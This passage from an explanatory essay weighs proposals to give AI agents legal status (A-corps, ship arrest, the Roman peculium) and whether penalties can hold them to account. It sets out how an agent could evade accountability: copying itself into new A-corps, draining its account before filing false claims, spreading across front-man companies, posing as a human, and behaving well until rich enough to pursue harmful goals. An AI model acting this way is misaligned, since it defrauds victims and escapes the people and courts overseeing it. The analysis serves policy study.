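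This is an economic prediction about entities that don't exist yet. Victims of badly managed A-corps also bear losses while those A-corps are failing. The agent's stake in the money is weaker than the argument suggests, because the money ultimately belongs to the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take everything out as dividends and close the A-corp. An owner could also replace whatever a court confiscates, and then the penalty would fall on the owner and hardly hinder the agent.

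### Arrested ships and Roman funds

Courts have penalised things in place of people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the victim brings the case against the ship. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the victim from the proceeds, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious or did anything wrong.

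Leibo and colleagues would hold some AI agents themselves to account. They describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. They expect such ownerless agents to become common, though they offer hypothetical scenarios, not real cases. A dead person's property normally passes to heirs or to the state, so agents with hidden owners will probably be more common than agents with none.

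Ship arrest works because a ship is valuable, can't copy itself and eventually has to enter a port. Seized software may be worth nothing if anyone can download the same model. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts instead seize an agent's registration, which would represent its right to do business. Losing the registration would stop the agent from trading, but wouldn't compensate anyone it owed unless the agent also had money.

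Under Roman law, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, with which to do business. The owner was liable for the business's debts only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance before it can operate.

The Roman fund protected the owner as well as the slave's trading partners. If an agent's fund contains $5,000 and the shop loses $200,000, the shop recovers 2.5% of its loss, so the fund helps victims only if somebody sets an adequate minimum. The precedent is also uncomfortable because Roman law treated human beings as property. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that some arguments for AI personhood draw on the dark history of slavery.

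### Three ways to escape the penalty

Suppose the fraudulent operator runs his agent through an A-corp. Every claim has a signature, so the shop can trace every false claim it spots, which is 10% of all false claims. A $300 penalty then makes false claims unprofitable, just as a $300 deposit would. An A-corp that can pay, and whose managers care about its money, has no reason to file false claims. The table shows whether each of the four premises still holds when the agent tries to escape.

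| Premise | Agent copies itself | Agent empties its account first | Agent is indifferent to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't monitor every act | Holds, with more copies to watch | Weak, since software can block the transfer | Holds |
| The agent responds to penalties | Holds | Holds, and explains the transfer | Fails |
| The penalty has a stable target | Fails if a copy works through another A-corp | Holds | Holds |
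| Resources provide the target | Holds if starting again is expensive | Fails unless the money is locked | Can stop the agent but not deter it |

The easiest way for an agent to escape accountability is to copy itself. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which abandons its debts and reopens under a new name. Suppose the shop checks claims as they arrive and stops dealing with an A-corp once it catches a false claim. An A-corp with no money will, on average, file ten false claims, including the one the shop catches, and make $199.50. A copy of the agent can then start again through a new A-corp. This stays profitable unless each new A-corp costs at least $199.50 in registration fees or forfeited capital.

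Leibo and colleagues would also record which agent created which, put new agents on probation and make it hard for the offspring of penalised agents to register. Arbel and colleagues reply that copying is never free, because the original has to share its A-corp's money with the copy. A copy without an A-corp would be "unbanked", and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue.

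These replies don't cover copies that share a goal but run separate A-corps. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal can govern agents that care about their copies, provided the copies belong to the same A-corp. If an operator registers 100 A-corps and all their agents pursue the same total of refunds, the agents resemble the twins who are satisfied when either succeeds. A penalty on one A-corp leaves 99 to carry on. To deter them all, a court would have to prove that they were working together, which is the problem A-corps were meant to avoid. The registry would help if it showed one owner for all 100, but the operator could hide this by paying 100 front men.

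An agent can also move its money out of reach before it acts. If the A-corp's account is empty when the agent files 10,000 false claims, the operator keeps $199,500 and the shop can't collect the $300,000 in expected penalties. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to evade creditors, but this takes a lawsuit and fails if the recipient is out of reach too.

Locking the money in escrow works better. The locked amount has to exceed what the agent can take before somebody stops it, which is $199,500 in this case. But the escrow then serves the same purpose as the $300 deposit on each claim, which the shop could demand without making the agent a legal person. Legal status adds more where the victim never had a chance to demand a deposit. Arbel and colleagues mention a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle and a neighbour whose property a drone damages.

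The third agent has nothing to lose by being fined. If its task is to collect as many refunds as possible by tomorrow night, it has no use for money next month. At one claim every ten seconds, it will finish all 10,000 in about 28 hours, long before any court rules. An agent that honestly misreads the refund policy is indifferent to fines for a different reason, because it doesn't know it is doing anything that could be penalised. A large enough fine might lead it to check its reading of every policy, but only if it already suspects that it makes such mistakes.

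Arbel and colleagues rely on selection here, since A-corps that ignore penalties will eventually lose their money. That does little to help the shop if the operator can keep starting new ones. Taking away an agent's computing power still stops that agent, even if the prospect didn't deter it. Leibo and colleagues count removing a faulty agent among the main purposes of a penalty, along with deterrence, correction and satisfying people's desire for justice.

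### Owners who hide behind their agents

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl cite the case as a warning that legal personhood for AI agents could shield companies from liability and so weaken accountability.

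Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability by default, so owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. They point out that courts can already make a company's owners pay if the owners left it short of capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to conceal fraud. Someone who told an agent to do wrong, or carelessly built a harmful one, would remain personally liable.

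A stronger objection is that an A-corp can weaken even an honest owner's incentive to prevent errors. Suppose the refund company moves its agent into an A-corp with $5,000, and a court doesn't make the owner pay more. The $4,000 test that makes the $200,000 error less likely would then save the A-corp an average of only $300 a year. The test would be worthwhile only if the A-corp stood to lose at least about $67,000 from the error. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and it arises whether a person or an AI manager decides whether to run the test.

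Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as an incentive for people to use A-corps. But they conclude that registration will eventually have to be compulsory, which would make the incentive unnecessary. They are open to increasing owners' liability if experience shows a need for it. Requiring a minimum amount of capital, based on how much harm the agent could do, would be a more direct solution.

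### Companies without people

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies run by software would have their greatest advantage in crime. He builds on work by the law professor Shawn Bayern, who showed that anyone can give an algorithm the powers of a legal person by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Such an algorithm would be harder to catch than a human criminal and "impossible to punish", since it has no body and capture would be no threat to it. It could also hide behind layers of anonymous companies, which most American states will register.

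According to LoPucki, governments can't simply ban companies run by software, because states compete for the business of registering companies. A company that dislikes one state's rules can quickly move to another. Governments also often can't find out who controls a company, so they couldn't tell whether software was running it.

Public registration of A-corp owners would solve the anonymity problem only if the anonymous alternatives disappeared. Delaware and Wyoming don't require a new limited liability company to name its owners, and in January 2026 American companies were exempt from federal ownership reporting, according to the footnotes in *How to Count AIs*. A criminal would choose an ordinary company over an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues would respond by controlling access to American markets and computing power, which an entity registered elsewhere may still need. They disagree with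 LoPucki about punishment because they count the loss of resources as a penalty. Their view is convincing for an agent that is building up a business, while LoPucki's is convincing for one that expects to be discarded.

Successful A-corps might also gain enough wealth to shift power from people to AIs. An agent might behave well for years and pursue harmful goals only once it was rich enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that ambitious agents would seek resources anyway, and that courts could at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owned. Other A-corps that benefited from a stable legal order would have a reason to resist any A-corp that threatened it. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people, who would still elect the lawmakers.

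This reply depends on A-corps not influencing those elections. LoPucki notes that American companies have rights to free speech and political spending, and that an algorithm controlling a company could use both. Lawmakers would therefore have to choose which rights to give A-corps. Leibo and colleagues recommend making each such choice separately, so that a court could, for example, penalise an agent that had no right to vote. However, American courts might not let a legislature deny a company the right to political speech on the grounds that software runs it.

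### The case for keeping responsibility with people

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) answers the objection that AI systems aren't conscious by pointing out that corporations, trusts and states have legal status without consciousness. That shows a legislature could give agents a similar status, but not that penalties would work on them. Blycha and colleagues point out that when a corporation fails in its duties, the consequences can reach the humans who control it. Managers fear fines because they could lose their jobs, but in an A-corp the managers are AIs and only the owners are human.

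Desai and Riedl consider it a mistake to treat software like a human agent. They would keep responsibility with people and companies and use technical controls to limit what agents can do. Websites and payment companies can check who an agent's user is, enforce spending limits and turn away agents that cause trouble. If a company's shopping agent produced too many returns, other firms would soon refuse its requests. Developers could also train agents to avoid conflicts of interest, as the law already expects of human agents.

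These controls prevent many losses in ordinary commerce, and they don't depend on an unproven theory of how AIs respond to fines. Desai and Riedl's approach helps less when the controls fail and the owner can't pay. But an A-corp can't compensate the victim in that case either, unless someone required the owner to fund it beforehand.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes one intermediate position, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to treat agents as "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not the status of persons. Developers would design them to refuse illegal orders, even from their principals. This could stop the refund agent from obeying a fraudulent operator, but it wouldn't compensate the shop if the agent obeyed anyway.

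### Agents outside the registry

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people will register their agents voluntarily. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity. Others would rather not know who they are dealing with, because checking costs money and loses customers. A hosting firm that earns $20 a month from the operator has little reason to investigate him unless it might have to share his $200,000 debt. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that take significant actions to register and require businesses to check. Firms that failed to check could become jointly liable for the harm.

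Leibo and colleagues compare an agent without a valid registration to a medieval outlaw, who lost the protection of the law. Other agents and firms would refuse to serve this "digital outlaw" because they could be penalized for serving it. Few firms can train the most capable models, so Leibo and colleagues want those firms to check agents' credentials before letting them use a model.

All four authors of that proposal work at Google DeepMind, which develops such models, and they assume that model providers are already accountable. Their plan also has an obvious gap, because anyone can run a downloadable model without asking its developer. OpenClaw, an agent program that had two million weekly users by early 2026, runs on the user's own computer and works with whatever model the user chooses. Other firms would then have to refuse service:

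| Who refuses | What the refusal does | How the operator can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Cuts off the hosted model | Download a model |
| Computing or hosting firm | Makes large groups of agents harder to run | Use his own computers or hijacked ones |
| Payment firm | Keeps money from reaching him | Use a person's account or an anonymous digital currency |
| Shop or website | Blocks the claim itself | Pose as a human customer or steal a login |

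Refusing computing power would hinder an operator who needs thousands of agents at once, but not one who can wait 28 hours for a single agent to finish. Refusing to pay that second operator's claims matters more to him, since he files them for the money. It has no effect on agents pursuing something other than money, as most of those that attacked Hugging Face apparently were.

A shop or website can refuse an agent regardless of which model it uses, and a court may uphold the refusal. In March 2026, a judge issued a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from operating on Amazon's site without disclosing that it was an agent. An anonymous operator abroad would be much harder to stop than Perplexity, a well-known company with a great deal to lose.

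Arbel and colleagues want to exempt people who shop for themselves from any new checks, which creates the largest loophole. An unregistered agent can avoid the checks by posing as a human customer, and the shop often can't tell the difference. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people would sell their proof-of-humanity credentials to AIs, so they propose making the credentials non-transferable. People could rent them out anyway, so the shop would still need to limit refunds to verified accounts.

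Refusal of service also makes mistakes more serious. If a registry wrongly cancels the refund company's registration and every firm obeys, the company loses its payments, hosting and access to shops at once. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a lighter version could cover only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. This would limit the damage from mistaken cancellations but probably leave refund claims outside the registry.
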